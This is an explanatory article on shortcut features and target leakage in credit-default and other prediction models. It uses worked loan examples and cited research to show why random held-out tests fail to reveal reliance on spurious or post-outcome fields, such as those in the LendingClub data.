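# Shortcut features in credit and other high-stakes prediction models, and why test accuracy can hide them

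## What a shortcut feature is

A shortcut feature is an input that predicts the outcome in the available data and affects the model's predictions, but is irrelevant to the task the model's builders intended. In a well-known example from image recognition, a classifier can label cows correctly by detecting the grass behind them. The same failure occurs in models that predict loan repayment, flag fraudulent accounts or diagnose disease from X-rays. The usual accuracy test often doesn't reveal it, because the test records contain the same misleading pattern.

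### How a lender builds a default model

A default model estimates the probability that a borrower will stop paying. Its builder collects what past borrowers' files contained at an early date and looks up which of them had stopped paying by a later date.

The US Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007) documents one such model. The Federal Reserve obtained the credit records of 301,536 people as of June 30, 2003, and updated records as of December 31, 2004. The eighteen months between those dates are the "performance period", for which lenders commonly use 18 to 24 months. The staff classed a person as "bad" if, during that period, any account fell 90 days or more behind or ended in bankruptcy, repossession, charge-off or collection. People were "good" if every account was paid on time, apart from at most one payment that was 30 days late. Excluding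 people who fit neither group and people whose files were too sparse to score left 200,437.

The inputs were 312 summary fields that TransUnion, a credit bureau, had calculated from each file, such as the age of the oldest account. The staff cut each field into ranges and turned each range into a yes-or-no variable, choosing the cuts that best separated good borrowers from bad. They gave missing values their own variable, so a missing entry could count for or against someone. A stepwise procedure then picked fields one at a time. The staff required risk to rise or fall consistently along a field's range, but nobody had to explain why a field was correlated with default.

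Credit scoring has worked this way from the start. Any information that improved the prediction qualified, as Thomas, in *Consumer Credit Modelling*, describes the early philosophy, with "no attempt to build a causal or explanatory model". The main exceptions were legal: US law, for instance, bars race, religion and gender. The most common method is logistic regression, which fits the equation

log(p / (1 − p)) = w₀ + w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ + … + wₘXₘ

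Here p is the probability of default, the X's are the input fields and the w's are weights fitted to past outcomes. Lenders usually reverse the sign so that a high score means low risk, then refuse applicants who score below a chosen cut-off. Thomas reports a common view that the choice of statistical method matters less than having a timely, relevant and error-free sample. In one comparison of 17 methods on eight credit data sets, six methods each performed best on at least one set.

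### How builders test it

A flexible model can nearly memorize the outcomes it was fitted to, so builders hold some records back for testing. Typically they shuffle the file, fit the model on most of it and test it on the rest, which is called *same-source validation*. *External validation* uses records from another institution, place or population, and an *out-of-time test* uses records later than all the training records. All three can use the same performance measures and differ only in where the test records come from.

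The most common measure is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case (here, a loan that defaulted) above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Lenders often quote the Gini coefficient instead, which is 2 × AUC − 1.

AUC measures only how well a model ranks cases. Once a lender has set a cut-off, recall and positive predictive value also matter. *Recall* is the share of actual positive cases that the model flags, and *positive predictive value* is the share of flagged cases that are actually positive. Suppose 1,000 test loans include 100 defaults, and the model flags 150 loans, of which 60 default. Recall is 60% and positive predictive value is 40%. If the model is then used on a population with only 20 defaults per 1,000 loans and its error rates stay the same, recall is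 still 60%, but positive predictive value drops to about 11%. For every 1,000 loans, the model now catches 12 defaults instead of 60, while false alarms rise slightly from 90 to 98.

### Stars, moons and rats

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to more challenging conditions, such as real-world use. Its example is a small neural network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers broke the link between shape and position, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had been sorting by location.

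At least three rules solve the original task: classifying by shape, by the number of white pixels (moons are smaller), or by position. No test on pictures of the original kind can show which rule a model uses. Machine-learning researchers call it *underspecification* when many models score equally well on the same test but behave differently in use.

The idea is older than machine learning. Comparative psychologists call it "unintended cue learning". Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in colour, which rats can barely see, but were actually smelling the paint. The story is a personal communication from a colleague, so it works better as an illustration than as evidence. Clever Hans, a more famous example, was a horse that appeared to understand questions but was watching the questioners' faces.

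### From a correlation to a shortcut

Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut by its failure on a harder test, so someone has to run that test before the shortcut can be identified. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann and colleagues, 2024) builds on this definition but starts from the inputs.

Suppose a lender buys a competitor and merges their loan records. The competitor's loans defaulted more often, and its software stored employers' names in all capitals. In the merged records, loans with employers' names in all capitals are therefore more likely to have defaulted.

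A task, in this scheme, maps a set of input features to a target feature. Inputs are *relevant* if they belong to the intended way of solving the task. In a credit model, income, existing debts and payment history are relevant, but the letter case of an employer's name is not. A correlation function c(fᵢ, fⱼ) measures, from 0 to 1, how strongly two features go together. If the input fᵢ is outside the relevant set and fⱼ is the target, their correlation is *spurious*, and Steinmann and colleagues insist that this holds however strong it is. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) had earlier defined a spurious attribute as "non-predictive" of the label, which would exclude the most dangerous kind of misleading cue, one that accompanies the outcome every time.

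Spurious correlations are either *world-induced* or *sampling-induced*. World-induced correlations exist in the population itself. If people who apply for loans in the middle of the night default more often everywhere, a bigger and cleaner sample will still show the correlation, which is spurious only because the lender judges the hour irrelevant to the task. Sampling-induced correlations, such as the one with capital letters, come from how someone assembled the data.

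Lending data is always prone to sampling-induced correlations because lenders never see how rejected applicants would have repaid. Suppose a lender accepted unemployed applicants only when a branch manager knew they had large savings that weren't recorded in their files. Unemployment would then look harmless in the data, even though later unemployed applicants may have no savings.

The correlation becomes a shortcut when the model uses it. In the logistic equation above, this means the model gives the capital-letters field a weight large enough to change people's scores. A model could instead ignore the correlation and rely on income and debts, but ordinary training does little to ensure this, because it minimises prediction error without information about which fields are relevant. Training also tends to favour features that are easy to learn and free of noise. Letter case is recorded without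 error for every borrower, while applicants misstate their incomes and clerks mistype them, so the irrelevant field can be the better predictor.

The definition leaves people to judge which features are relevant. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) avoids that judgement by comparing training with deployment. It splits the input into a core part and a spurious part. In training, the spurious part adds information about the outcome beyond what the core part gives, but in deployment it adds none. The capital letters fit this definition. Among borrowers with equal incomes and debts, they still point to default in the merged file, but they stop doing so once every new application passes through one system. To apply the definition, however, the lender has to know what deployment data look like, which it does not know when it tests the model. The two definitions also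 disagree about the midnight applicants, because their pattern would persist in deployment. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field has no unified formal definition of a shortcut feature.

### Leakage, proxies, overfitting and drift

Four other problems get mixed up with shortcuts, and each calls for a different remedy.

*Target leakage* occurs when the training data include information that would not exist when the prediction has to be made. A loan file might include the total of late fees charged. That field predicts default very well, since the fees follow the missed payments, but it is empty on the day someone applies. The capital letters, by contrast, are available on the day of application but have nothing to do with repayment. *Leakage in data mining* (2012) uses a broader definition, covering any information about the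 target that should not legitimately be available. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) distinguish eight types of leakage in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* and find the problem widespread across the quantitative sciences.

The broad sense of leakage overlaps with shortcuts. For example, DataEval's *Data Leakage* counts it as leakage when an image model relies on the display overlaid on a picture instead of the target in it, and adds that only domain knowledge can settle whether a feature is legitimate. The narrow sense is based on timing, so a builder can tell whether a feature is legitimate in that sense by checking when its field was filled in.

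A *proxy* is a feature that stands in for a cause of the outcome without being a cause itself. For example, the age of a borrower's oldest account does not cause repayment, but people with an old account have usually managed credit for a long time. Most of the data that credit bureaus sell consists of proxies, and lenders use them deliberately. A proxy becomes a shortcut only if the model relies on it even though the lender does not consider it relevant. In lending law, "proxy" also means a field that stands in for race or another protected trait, as in the Inside Mortgage Finance headline *Credit Scores not Proxies for Loan Discrimination, Says Fed Report* (2007).

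*Overfitting* means that a model has learned accidents of individual training records. For example, if the only three borrowers who asked for exactly $7,350 all defaulted, the model might penalise that amount. Held-out records from the same source won't show this pattern, so the model is less accurate on them. A model that relies on a shortcut passes the same test because the shortcut's pattern appears throughout the data, including the held-out records.

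*Drift* is a change in the world after training. For example, a lender may start advertising to students and attract applicants unlike its earlier ones. Thomas separates this change in the "through the door" population from a weakening of the links between the fields and default, and lenders monitor both. Drift can degrade a model that contains no shortcut, but it can also expose a shortcut that did no visible damage for years, by removing the pattern the shortcut depended on. Thomas writes that lenders expect a scorecard to last no more than three to five years, which raises the suspicion that the models lack important factors. *Distribution shift* is the general term for any difference between the training data and the data a model is used on.

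### Why "non-causal" does not mean "harmful"

A *causal feature* influences the outcome, so changing it would change the risk. Losing a job is an example. Once the loan terms are fixed, a credit score is not a causal feature, because editing the number in a borrower's file would not change their ability to pay. Before then it can matter, since a low score may bring a higher interest rate and so a higher monthly payment. The Federal Reserve nevertheless told Congress in 2007 that credit scores predict borrower performance, according to Inside Mortgage Finance. They can do so because they summarise past behaviour, and the same habits and circumstances tend to produce future behaviour.

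In statistics, "spurious" means non-causal. The link between a credit score and default is spurious in this sense. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2026) gives the example of the link between the tide and the brightness of the night. The phase of the moon drives both, so changing the tide would not change how bright the night is. Moonlight would still predict the tide fairly well, and could continue to do so.

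A causal link does not guarantee a reliable prediction either. Steinmann and colleagues describe a chain, A → B → C, in which predicting C from A fails once someone intervenes on C directly. In lending, for example, job loss leads to missed payments, which lead to collection proceedings. If a government suspends collections, job loss stops predicting them, although it causes as much hardship as before. Models restricted to causal features may still predict better in new settings, but that is an empirical question.

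Machine-learning researchers, for their part, rarely use "spurious" in the statistical sense. Bell and Wang read 287 papers on the subject and found that only 12 relied on causality. The rest mostly judged a correlation by one or more of four practical standards, and the verdict on a single field can change with the standard. An applicant's postcode shows how:

| What "spurious" means | Papers (of 287) | Is the postcode spurious? |
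|---|---|---|
| Not causal | 12 (4%) | Yes, unless moving house would itself change the risk |
| Not relevant to the task | 104 (36%) | Only if the lender considers the local economy beside the point |
| Does not generalise to new data | 126 (44%) | No, as long as districts keep their relative default rates |
| Not what a human would use | 53 (18%) | No, if an experienced loan officer would look at it |
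| Socially or ethically harmful | 80 (28%) | Yes, if it stands in for race |

The counts overlap because many papers use several standards. The last column applies the standards to lending and is not part of the survey.

Bell and Wang find a gap in each of the four standards. Judging relevance requires a clear statement of the task, which many projects never write down. Human-likeness is an odd requirement for systems built to outperform humans. Harm can come from a true and stable correlation, as when a filter for abusive posts penalises every mention of a group that attracts a lot of abuse. Generalisation, the most popular standard, means little until someone specifies the new data, since no correlation holds under every conceivable change. They conclude that spuriousness is rarely a property of the data and mostly depends on what the developer wants.

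That seems right about relevance and harm, but a lender is still better placed than a developer of image classifiers because it can specify what it wants to predict and for whom. The outcome might be a payment 90 days late within eighteen months, and the people might be next year's applicants, including those from regions and sales channels that the old data barely covers. Whether a field keeps its predictive value for those people is then a factual question that later loan records can settle.

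## Why a test sample from the same source cannot expose a shortcut

A random test sample contains the same spurious correlations as the training data, in roughly the same proportions, so a model that relies on them can still score well. A hypothetical loan file shows how much the test can miss.

### A worked example

A lender has records of 10,000 loans, of which 1,000 defaulted. When an application comes through one broker, the lender's software can't read the applicant's length of employment and stores −9 instead, a placeholder code like those in real credit files. The broker's customers default unusually often. The code appears for 800 of the defaulters and 450 of the 9,000 payers. High debt appears for 600 defaulters and 900 payers. It is a causal feature because larger monthly payments are harder to keep up.

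A rule that flags everyone with the code is right about 800 defaulters and 8,550 payers, which makes its accuracy 93.5%. Flagging everyone with high debt gives 87%. That is worse than flagging nobody, which would be right about all 9,000 payers and score 90%. Accuracy is a poor guide when defaults are rare, so AUC is more useful here. For a yes/no flag it has a simple formula:

AUC = (1 + true positive rate − false positive rate) / 2

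The true positive rate is another name for recall, and the false positive rate is the share of payers that the rule flags. The formula comes from comparing a randomly drawn defaulter with a randomly drawn payer. The code ranks them correctly if the defaulter has the code and the payer doesn't, which has probability 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. If both have it or neither does, the pair is tied. Ties have probability 0.80 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.23 and count half, so the AUC is 0.76 + 0.115 = 0.875. For high debt the formula gives (1 + 0.60 − 0.10) / 2 = 0.75.

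Suppose the lender set aside 2,000 of these loans at random before building anything. On average, the test sample contains 200 defaulters, 160 of them with the code, and 1,800 payers, 90 of them with the code. Recall is again 80% and the AUC is again 0.875. Random variation is small, since in about 95% of samples with 200 defaulters, between 149 and 171 of them have the code. The lender concludes that the code predicts default better than debt does, which is true for these loans.

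Then a software update fixes the broker's applications. The code now appears only when an applicant leaves the question blank, which 5% of defaulters and 5% of payers do. The code rule's recall falls from 80% to 5%, and its AUC falls to 0.5. Its accuracy falls only to 86%, because it still classifies most payers correctly. The debt rule performs as before.

A real model would combine the two fields. If the code and high debt occur independently among defaulters and among payers, logistic regression gives the code a weight of 4.33 and high debt a weight of 2.60. The predicted risk of default is then 91% for people with both, 44% for the code alone, 12% for high debt alone and 1% for neither. A lender that refuses everyone above 20% therefore refuses everyone with the code and no one else. After the update, 570 of every 1,000 defaulters have high debt and no code, and the lender accepts all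 of them.

| Model | Recall before → after | Accuracy before → after | AUC before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 80% → 5% | 93.5% → 86% | 0.875 → 0.5 |
| High debt only | 60% → 60% | 87% → 87% | 0.75 → 0.75 |
| Both, refusing above 20% risk | 80% → 5% | 93.5% → 86% | 0.93 → 0.73 |

The combined model has the best AUC on the random test sample. After the update, it ranks borrowers slightly worse than debt alone does, because it still places borrowers with only the code above borrowers with only high debt.

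### What the held-out error estimates

Let P be the distribution that the lender's records come from, and err_P(f) the probability that a model f misclassifies a new loan drawn from P. Each held-out loan is a random draw from P that played no part in fitting f. The share of held-out loans that f gets wrong, written êrr, is therefore an unbiased estimate of err_P(f). Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits how far off the estimate is likely to be when there are n test loans:

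Pr(|êrr − err_P(f)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

With n = 2,000, the right-hand side equals 0.05 when ε is about 0.03. If the code rule gets 6.5% of the test loans wrong, the lender can be 95% confident that the rule's error under P is within about 3 percentage points of 6.5%. The inequality depends only on how many answers are right or wrong, not on which inputs f used, so the guarantee holds equally for a rule based on a placeholder code and one based on debt.

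Let Q be the distribution of loans after the software update. The difference between the error the lender will experience and the error it measured has two parts:

err_Q(f) − êrr = [err_P(f) − êrr] + [err_Q(f) − err_P(f)]

The first bracket is sampling error, and more data reduces it. With 200,000 test loans, Hoeffding's limit is 0.3 points instead of 3. The second bracket is the effect of the update. For the code rule it is 7.5 points, and testing on ten million old loans would not change it.

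Cross-validation doesn't help with the second bracket either. In the five-fold version, the lender splits its records into five parts, tests a model on each part after fitting it to the other four, and averages the results. This makes better use of a small file and gives a steadier estimate, but all five parts came through the old software. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a same-source test as a kind of contract that covers only a model's aggregate performance on future data drawn from P.

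*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual form of theorems about the second bracket, which is that a model's accuracy on two distributions can differ by at most the distance between the distributions. Total variation, one such distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any event. In the example it is 0.075, because the update removes the code from 75% of defaulters and defaulters are 10% of borrowers. No model's accuracy can therefore change by more than 7.5 percentage points. This bound is the same for the code rule, which loses all 7.5 points, and the debt rule, which loses none. The lender also couldn't have calculated the distance in advance without knowing Q.

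The same pattern appears in much larger systems. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) examines reward models that score answers to questions about images. It reports that text-only shortcuts, which ignore the image, reach high accuracy on test data from the training distribution but generalise poorly to data from other sources.

### Why training picks the shortcut

In the loan example, the model uses the code because training minimises error under P, where the code carries information about default that debt doesn't. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates the effect of strengthening such a cue. The label depended on a shape feature, while a colour feature agreed with the label with probability p in training and 1 − p in a shifted test. As p rose from 0.5 to 0.98, an ordinary classifier's training accuracy climbed towards 99% and its accuracy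 on the shifted test fell to 14%. A classifier restricted to shape stayed near 85% on both. Reversing the cue is a harsher test than most lenders will face, because a software update usually makes a code uninformative rather than a sign of good credit.

Models sometimes use shortcuts they don't need. The usual explanation is *simplicity bias*, the preference for easily learned features mentioned earlier. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* adds that models can pick up a shortcut even when it isn't the easier pattern. It also notes that models with more parameters than they need are especially prone to shortcuts, because they can memorise the training cases where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

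Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, simulated a prediction task in which the shortcut was unnecessary. Each record had 300 inputs. One always equalled the label, +1 or −1, so a model could be perfect by using that input alone. Another was a shortcut that agreed with the label in 90% of training records, and its values were ten times as large. The other 298 were random noise. They trained a linear model on 1,000 records with the standard logistic loss, then tested it on 1,000 records in which the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time. Training accuracy was 100%, but test accuracy was below 40%. Test accuracy was still below 50% after 50,000 passes through the training data.

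When a linear model can separate two classes completely, many sets of weights will do so. Gradient descent, the standard fitting procedure, moves towards the *max-margin* solution, which has the smallest weights that put every training record at least a fixed distance on the correct side of the boundary. Using the shortcut keeps the weights small because its values are ten times larger, so a weight of 0.1 on it has the same effect as a weight of 1 on the true feature. The shortcut gives the wrong answer for about 100 of the 1,000 training records, and the model corrects those by memorising their noise.

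Memorised noise doesn't help a model predict new records. Test accuracy was about 90% on records where the shortcut gave the right answer and about 30% where it didn't. In a same-source test, where the shortcut is right for 90% of records, these figures imply roughly 84% accuracy. A builder would have seen that the model was overfitting, but not that it would be less accurate than a coin toss once the shortcut reversed.

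Puli and colleagues prove that this can happen even when a model has fewer parameters than training records. Their result covers ordinary logistic regression trained by gradient descent, and lenders often regard logistic regression as the safe choice. The proof requires an input that determines the label exactly. This is realistic for recognising hair colour in a photograph but not for predicting default, because nothing in a loan file determines whether the borrower will default. When a default model uses a shortcut, the more likely reason is that the shortcut improves its predictions on the available data.

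The max-margin explanation is also incomplete. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analyse linear networks trained on data that fall into clusters, most of which follow the shortcut. Features tied to the larger clusters are learned faster, and they still count for more when training has finished. In the simplest case the final weight on a cluster's feature is

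w = πm / (s + πm²)

where π is the cluster's share of the data, m the distance of its centre from zero and s the average variance within clusters. If s were zero, π would cancel out and the size of the cluster wouldn't matter. With m = 1 and s = 1, a cluster holding 45% of the data gets a weight of 0.31, and one holding 5% gets 0.05. Lim and colleagues show that the preference can persist when training also controls the margins, which was the remedy that Puli and colleagues had proposed. Their proofs concern linear networks, though experiments with larger image models gave similar results.

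Careful tuning can also make a model rely more on a shortcut. *Ridge regression* is linear regression with a penalty, λ, on the sum of the squared weights. The penalty reduces overfitting, and builders commonly choose its size by trying several values and keeping the one with the lowest held-out error. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) studies how the penalty affects reliance on a shortcut when the outcome depends only on a "core" part of the input and a "spurious" part is correlated with the core. The paper measures this reliance by replacing the core part with an unrelated one and calculating C, the covariance between the model's output on the altered input and the label of the original. For example, if the boat in a picture of a boat on blue water is replaced with an unrelated object, the test is whether the model's output still leans towards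 "boat".

With no penalty and many more records than inputs, C is close to zero. Adding a small penalty lowers the held-out error and raises C. Bombari and Mondelli prove that, under assumptions including normally distributed data and enough records, the λ with the lowest same-source error lies in a range where C is positive and still increasing. When the core input and the shortcut are nearly identical, a weight of 1 on the core input adds 1 to the sum of squares. A weight of 0.5 on each adds only 0.5 and gives almost the same predictions, so the penalty moves weight onto the shortcut.

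Relying on the shortcut improves predictions as long as boats keep appearing on blue water, but makes them worse when the core and spurious parts vary independently. If outputs and labels both have mean 0 and variance 1, the expected squared error in this new setting is at least 2 − 2√(1 − C²), so a C of 0.6 means an error of at least 0.4. A lender that picks its penalty by held-out error may be choosing more reliance on a shortcut without having looked at the field involved.

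### Many models with the same score

In the loan example, the code scored higher than debt on the test. With slightly different numbers, the test would have given no basis for choosing between two fields. Suppose that recent missed payments on other debts also appear for 800 defaulters and 450 payers, the same counts as the code. Both fields then have an AUC of 0.875 on the test. After the software update, the AUC for missed payments stays at 0.875, while the AUC for the code drops to 0.5. Which field the model relies on may depend on the order in which the training software processes them.

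Underspecification means that models that do equally well on the test can fail in different ways, and an arbitrary detail of training determines which one the builder gets. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from the case in which a shortcut improves the test score, where every well-fitted model should learn the shortcut and fail in the same way.

Their simplest example is an epidemic. In a standard model, early infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is how fast the disease spreads and D is how long people remain infectious. Early case counts determine only that difference. β = 0.3 with D = 10 days gives growth of 0.2 a day, and so does β = 0.7 with D = 2 days. The two versions fit the early data equally well, although each infected person infects an average of three others in the first and 1.4 in the second. In their simulations, models that fit the early data equally well predicted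 peaks that differed by orders of magnitude.

D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same problem in practical systems. They trained each kind of model many times, changing only something that shouldn't matter, usually the random seed that sets the starting weights. They checked that the models scored nearly equally on a test sample from the same source, then ran "stress tests" on data that differed from the training data in a relevant way.

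The experiment closest to credit scoring used linear models that predict eye pressure from genetic variants. Many variants are near-duplicates, so geneticists group them and keep one from each group. The researchers built 1,000 models by varying which ones they kept. All performed similarly on British participants in the UK Biobank, a large medical database, but their performance on non-British participants varied far more. The rank correlation between performance on the two groups was 0.135, so picking the model that did best on the British test was little better than picking one at random for non-British participants. Credit files have similar near-duplicates. Many fields in the Federal Reserve's default model, for example, summarised overlapping parts of the same payment history.

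Image classifiers gave a similar result. Fifty copies of the image network ResNet-50, differing only in their random seeds, averaged 75.9% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of these photographs, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Thirty copies of a much larger network, first trained on a far bigger set of images, averaged 86.2% on the ordinary test, and their spread also grew by about ten times or more on some kinds of distortion. For both networks, a copy's score on the ordinary photographs at best weakly predicted its score on the distorted ones.

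Models with nearly the same test accuracy can rely on a shortcut to different degrees. Researchers tested 100 versions of BERT, a language model, on working out whom a pronoun refers to. All scored between 96.0% and 96.5% on the standard test. The researchers then gave the models sentences that mentioned a profession and measured the correlation between each model's use of the pronoun's gender and the actual share of women in that profession. This correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 across the models and was almost unrelated to test accuracy. A model could therefore score well without relying strongly on the gender stereotype, but the standard test couldn't identify which models relied on it less.

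The medical evidence is more mixed. Ten models for detecting diabetic eye disease varied more in performance on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the ordinary test. Chance would not easily explain the difference (p = 0.007), but only 287 images came from the new camera. In a comparison of ten skin-disease models across skin types, sampling noise could account for most of the extra variation.

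Their last experiment used the hospital records of 703,782 US Department of Veterans Affairs patients to predict acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. Staff usually take blood in the morning, but they also test patients who need closer monitoring at other hours, so the time of a test can indicate a patient's risk. Fifteen models, built from five seeds and three network designs, scored similarly on the ordinary test. When the researchers shifted the recorded times and removed blood tests that weren't directly relevant to the diagnosis, performance fell by amounts that varied between models. Two models that differed only in their seeds each changed many decisions, mostly for different patients or at different times.

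In a preliminary follow-up, a kidney model trained without the time of day did just as well on the ordinary test. When a task is underspecified, removing the shortcut can leave test accuracy unchanged, because another equally good solution exists. But in the first loan example, removing it would have lowered the AUC on the old loans from 0.93 to 0.75. A builder who refuses to give up any test accuracy could therefore remove the shortcut from the kidney model but not from the loan model.

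### When better test scores do carry over

A serious objection is that models that do better on familiar data usually do better on unfamiliar data too. Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, ranging from logistic regression and nearest neighbours to modern neural networks. They compared each model's accuracy on test data from the same source as its training data with its accuracy on data from a different source. For many pairs of data sets, the two accuracies lay almost exactly on a straight line after a transformation that spreads out scores close to 0% and 100%. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the line explained 99.5% of the variation in accuracy on a newly collected version of the test set. For models tested on satellite images from later years, it explained 98.4% of the variation in accuracy in the worst-performing region.

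If this held everywhere, a lender could use a random test sample to choose its model and expect that model to remain the best after conditions changed. But it still wouldn't know how accurate the model would be under the new conditions. Models generally lost accuracy on the new data, even when their ranking stayed the same.

The pattern does not hold everywhere, and Miller and colleagues report some of the exceptions. In one, models had to detect tumours in Camelyon17, a data set of tissue images from several hospitals. Models with 95% accuracy on the hospitals they were trained on scored from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at a new one. Another exception arose when random noise was added to the CIFAR-10 photographs. The line explained 44% of the variation when the noise was independent from pixel to pixel, but 93% when the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the photographs.

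Their theoretical model suggests why shortcuts are likely to be exceptions. It produces a straight line when the data shift in a random direction unrelated to the models under test. If an adversary who knows the models chooses the direction, the line can disappear. No adversary planned the software update in the loan example, but it changed the field that one model relied on and another did not. After the update, the code rule went from being the more accurate model to the less accurate one.

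The line is also less useful for choosing among models with similar test scores. The CIFAR-10 models differed widely in quality, and a model that is much better overall will probably be better on new photographs too. The ResNet-50 copies differed by only about a tenth of a point, and with differences that small, the seed could matter more than the test score. Lenders often have to choose among several scorecards whose AUCs are almost equal. Miller and colleagues also tested only image data sets, so there is little reason to assume that the line holds for loan files.

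*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) later showed that noisy data combined with irrelevant "nuisance" features can be enough to reverse the relationship, making accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data negatively correlated. Shortcut features can have the same effect, according to the paper, by overshadowing the more complex features that the task requires. When this happens, the model with the best test score tends to be one of the worst for later use.

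*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) describes retraining two models that answer questions about images. The training data included more and more examples in which a familiar shortcut leads to the wrong answer. Both models improved on new examples of that kind, including types of shortcut they hadn't seen in training, but got worse on ordinary questions. A test made up only of ordinary questions would have shown the decline and missed the improvement.

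Several methods exist for predicting how accurate a model will be on shifted data. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared them and found that they failed on data sets whose subgroups carried a strong spurious correlation. The same kind of prediction worked reasonably well on subgroups formed from single image categories, without such a correlation. Average rank correlations between predicted and actual performance there ranged from 0.64 to 0.79.

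## LendingClub loans: fields recorded after the outcome

LendingClub, a US company, began in 2007 as an online marketplace where investors funded other people's personal loans. The loans were unsecured, ranged from $1,000 to $40,000, and usually lasted three years and at most five, according to *Did Fintech Loans Default More During the COVID-19 Pandemic?* (Jagtiani, Lemieux and Goldstein, 2023). LendingClub registered these investments as securities, and *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) attributes the public loan records to US Securities and Exchange Commission disclosure rules. LendingClub has since become a bank and closed the marketplace, but copies of the records remain on Kaggle, a site for sharing data sets. One widely used version covers loans made from 2007 to 2018. It has severe target leakage because many of its fields contain information from after the lending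 decision.

### One row per loan

RDocumentation's *Lending Club data* describes the file as a record of every loan issued, with its current status and latest payment information. Each loan has one row. Some fields record details from the application, such as the loan's purpose and the borrower's income, debts and credit score. LendingClub updated the rest over the life of the loan.

*Credit risk prediction in an imbalanced social lending environment* (2018) lists fields its researchers removed as leaks. They include the outstanding principal, the total payments, the principal, interest and late fees received, and the date and amount of the last payment. Two others, recoveries and the collection fee, concern loans that LendingClub had already "charged off", or written off as losses. The file also has two sets of scores from FICO, the standard US credit score, one from the application and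 one that LendingClub obtained most recently.

Three hypothetical borrowers show how these fields reveal the outcome. Each borrows $10,000 for three years at 1% a month, so the monthly instalment is $332. The first stops paying after ten instalments, the second pays off the remaining balance in month 11, and the third pays on schedule to the end.

| Field in the final record | Defaults after 10 payments | Repays early | Repays on schedule |
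|---|---|---|---|
| Principal received | $2,429 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Interest received | $893 | $968 | $1,957 |
| Last payment | $332 | $7,647 | $332 |

A model can classify all three by checking whether the principal received is less than the loan amount. The same check would work for practically every finished loan in the file, but it can't help assess applicants, because the principal received is zero when someone applies and the rule would flag everybody.

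A model can still infer the outcome after the principal field is deleted. A last payment far above the instalment means that the borrower paid the loan off early. If the last payment was an ordinary instalment, the interest received shows whether the borrower completed the schedule. The full schedule produces $1,957 in interest, while $893 means that the payments stopped. The model can calculate the expected instalment and total interest from the loan amount, term and interest rate, which are all legitimate inputs.

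A model that relies on fields recorded after the outcome scores well on a random test split because the test rows come from the same finished records. An out-of-time test can miss the problem too. If a lender trains a model on loans from 2014 and tests it on loans from 2016, the 2016 rows also contain the payments that borrowers went on to make, and unpaid principal is linked to default just as strongly in both years. To get a realistic score, the lender has to restore each test record to what it contained on the day of the application, or delete every field that changed afterwards.

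### A model with 98% accuracy

Núñez Mora, Moncayo and colleagues (2023), in *Loan Default Prediction*, used a later version of the file, with 140 fields and 2,925,493 loans issued up to September 2020. They kept loans that borrowers had fully paid or LendingClub had charged off, trained on a random 60% of them and tested on the rest. Their model was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

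The model classified 98% of the test loans correctly, compared with 81% for predicting that nobody defaults. It flagged 101,096 of the 107,677 defaulters, a recall of 94%, and its positive predictive value was 95%. The AUC formula for yes-or-no predictions gives 0.96. Logistic regression on the same fields reached 94% accuracy and an AUC of 0.91.

The study's definitions show that four of the model's nine fields were recorded after the loan was made: the latest FICO score, the last payment amount, the interest received to date and a debt-settlement flag. The flag marks charged-off borrowers who are working with a debt-settlement company, so only a defaulter can have a "yes".

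Núñez Mora and colleagues had noticed part of the problem. They removed the fields about recoveries because those explained default trivially, then dropped fields that had a correlation above 0.8 with another field. The correlation check removes duplicate fields, but the last payment and the interest received can both pass it because each leaks different information about the outcome.

The three most important inputs in the finished model were the latest FICO score, the last payment and the interest received. A borrower's FICO score falls after missed payments, so the latest score is partly a record of the default. Its importance is therefore weak evidence of how well the score at application would have predicted default. The study, however, takes the ranking as evidence that traditional credit-scoring variables influence default, and suggests that start-ups could use the results to build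 risk models.

Other studies differ in whether they use fields recorded after the loan was made. *An Interpretable Loan Credit Evaluation Method Based on Rule Representation Learner* (2023) also lists the last payment amount among its inputs. *Beyond Aggregate Calibration* (2026) uses eleven fields, including income, loan purpose and home ownership, all of which were available when LendingClub made the loan.

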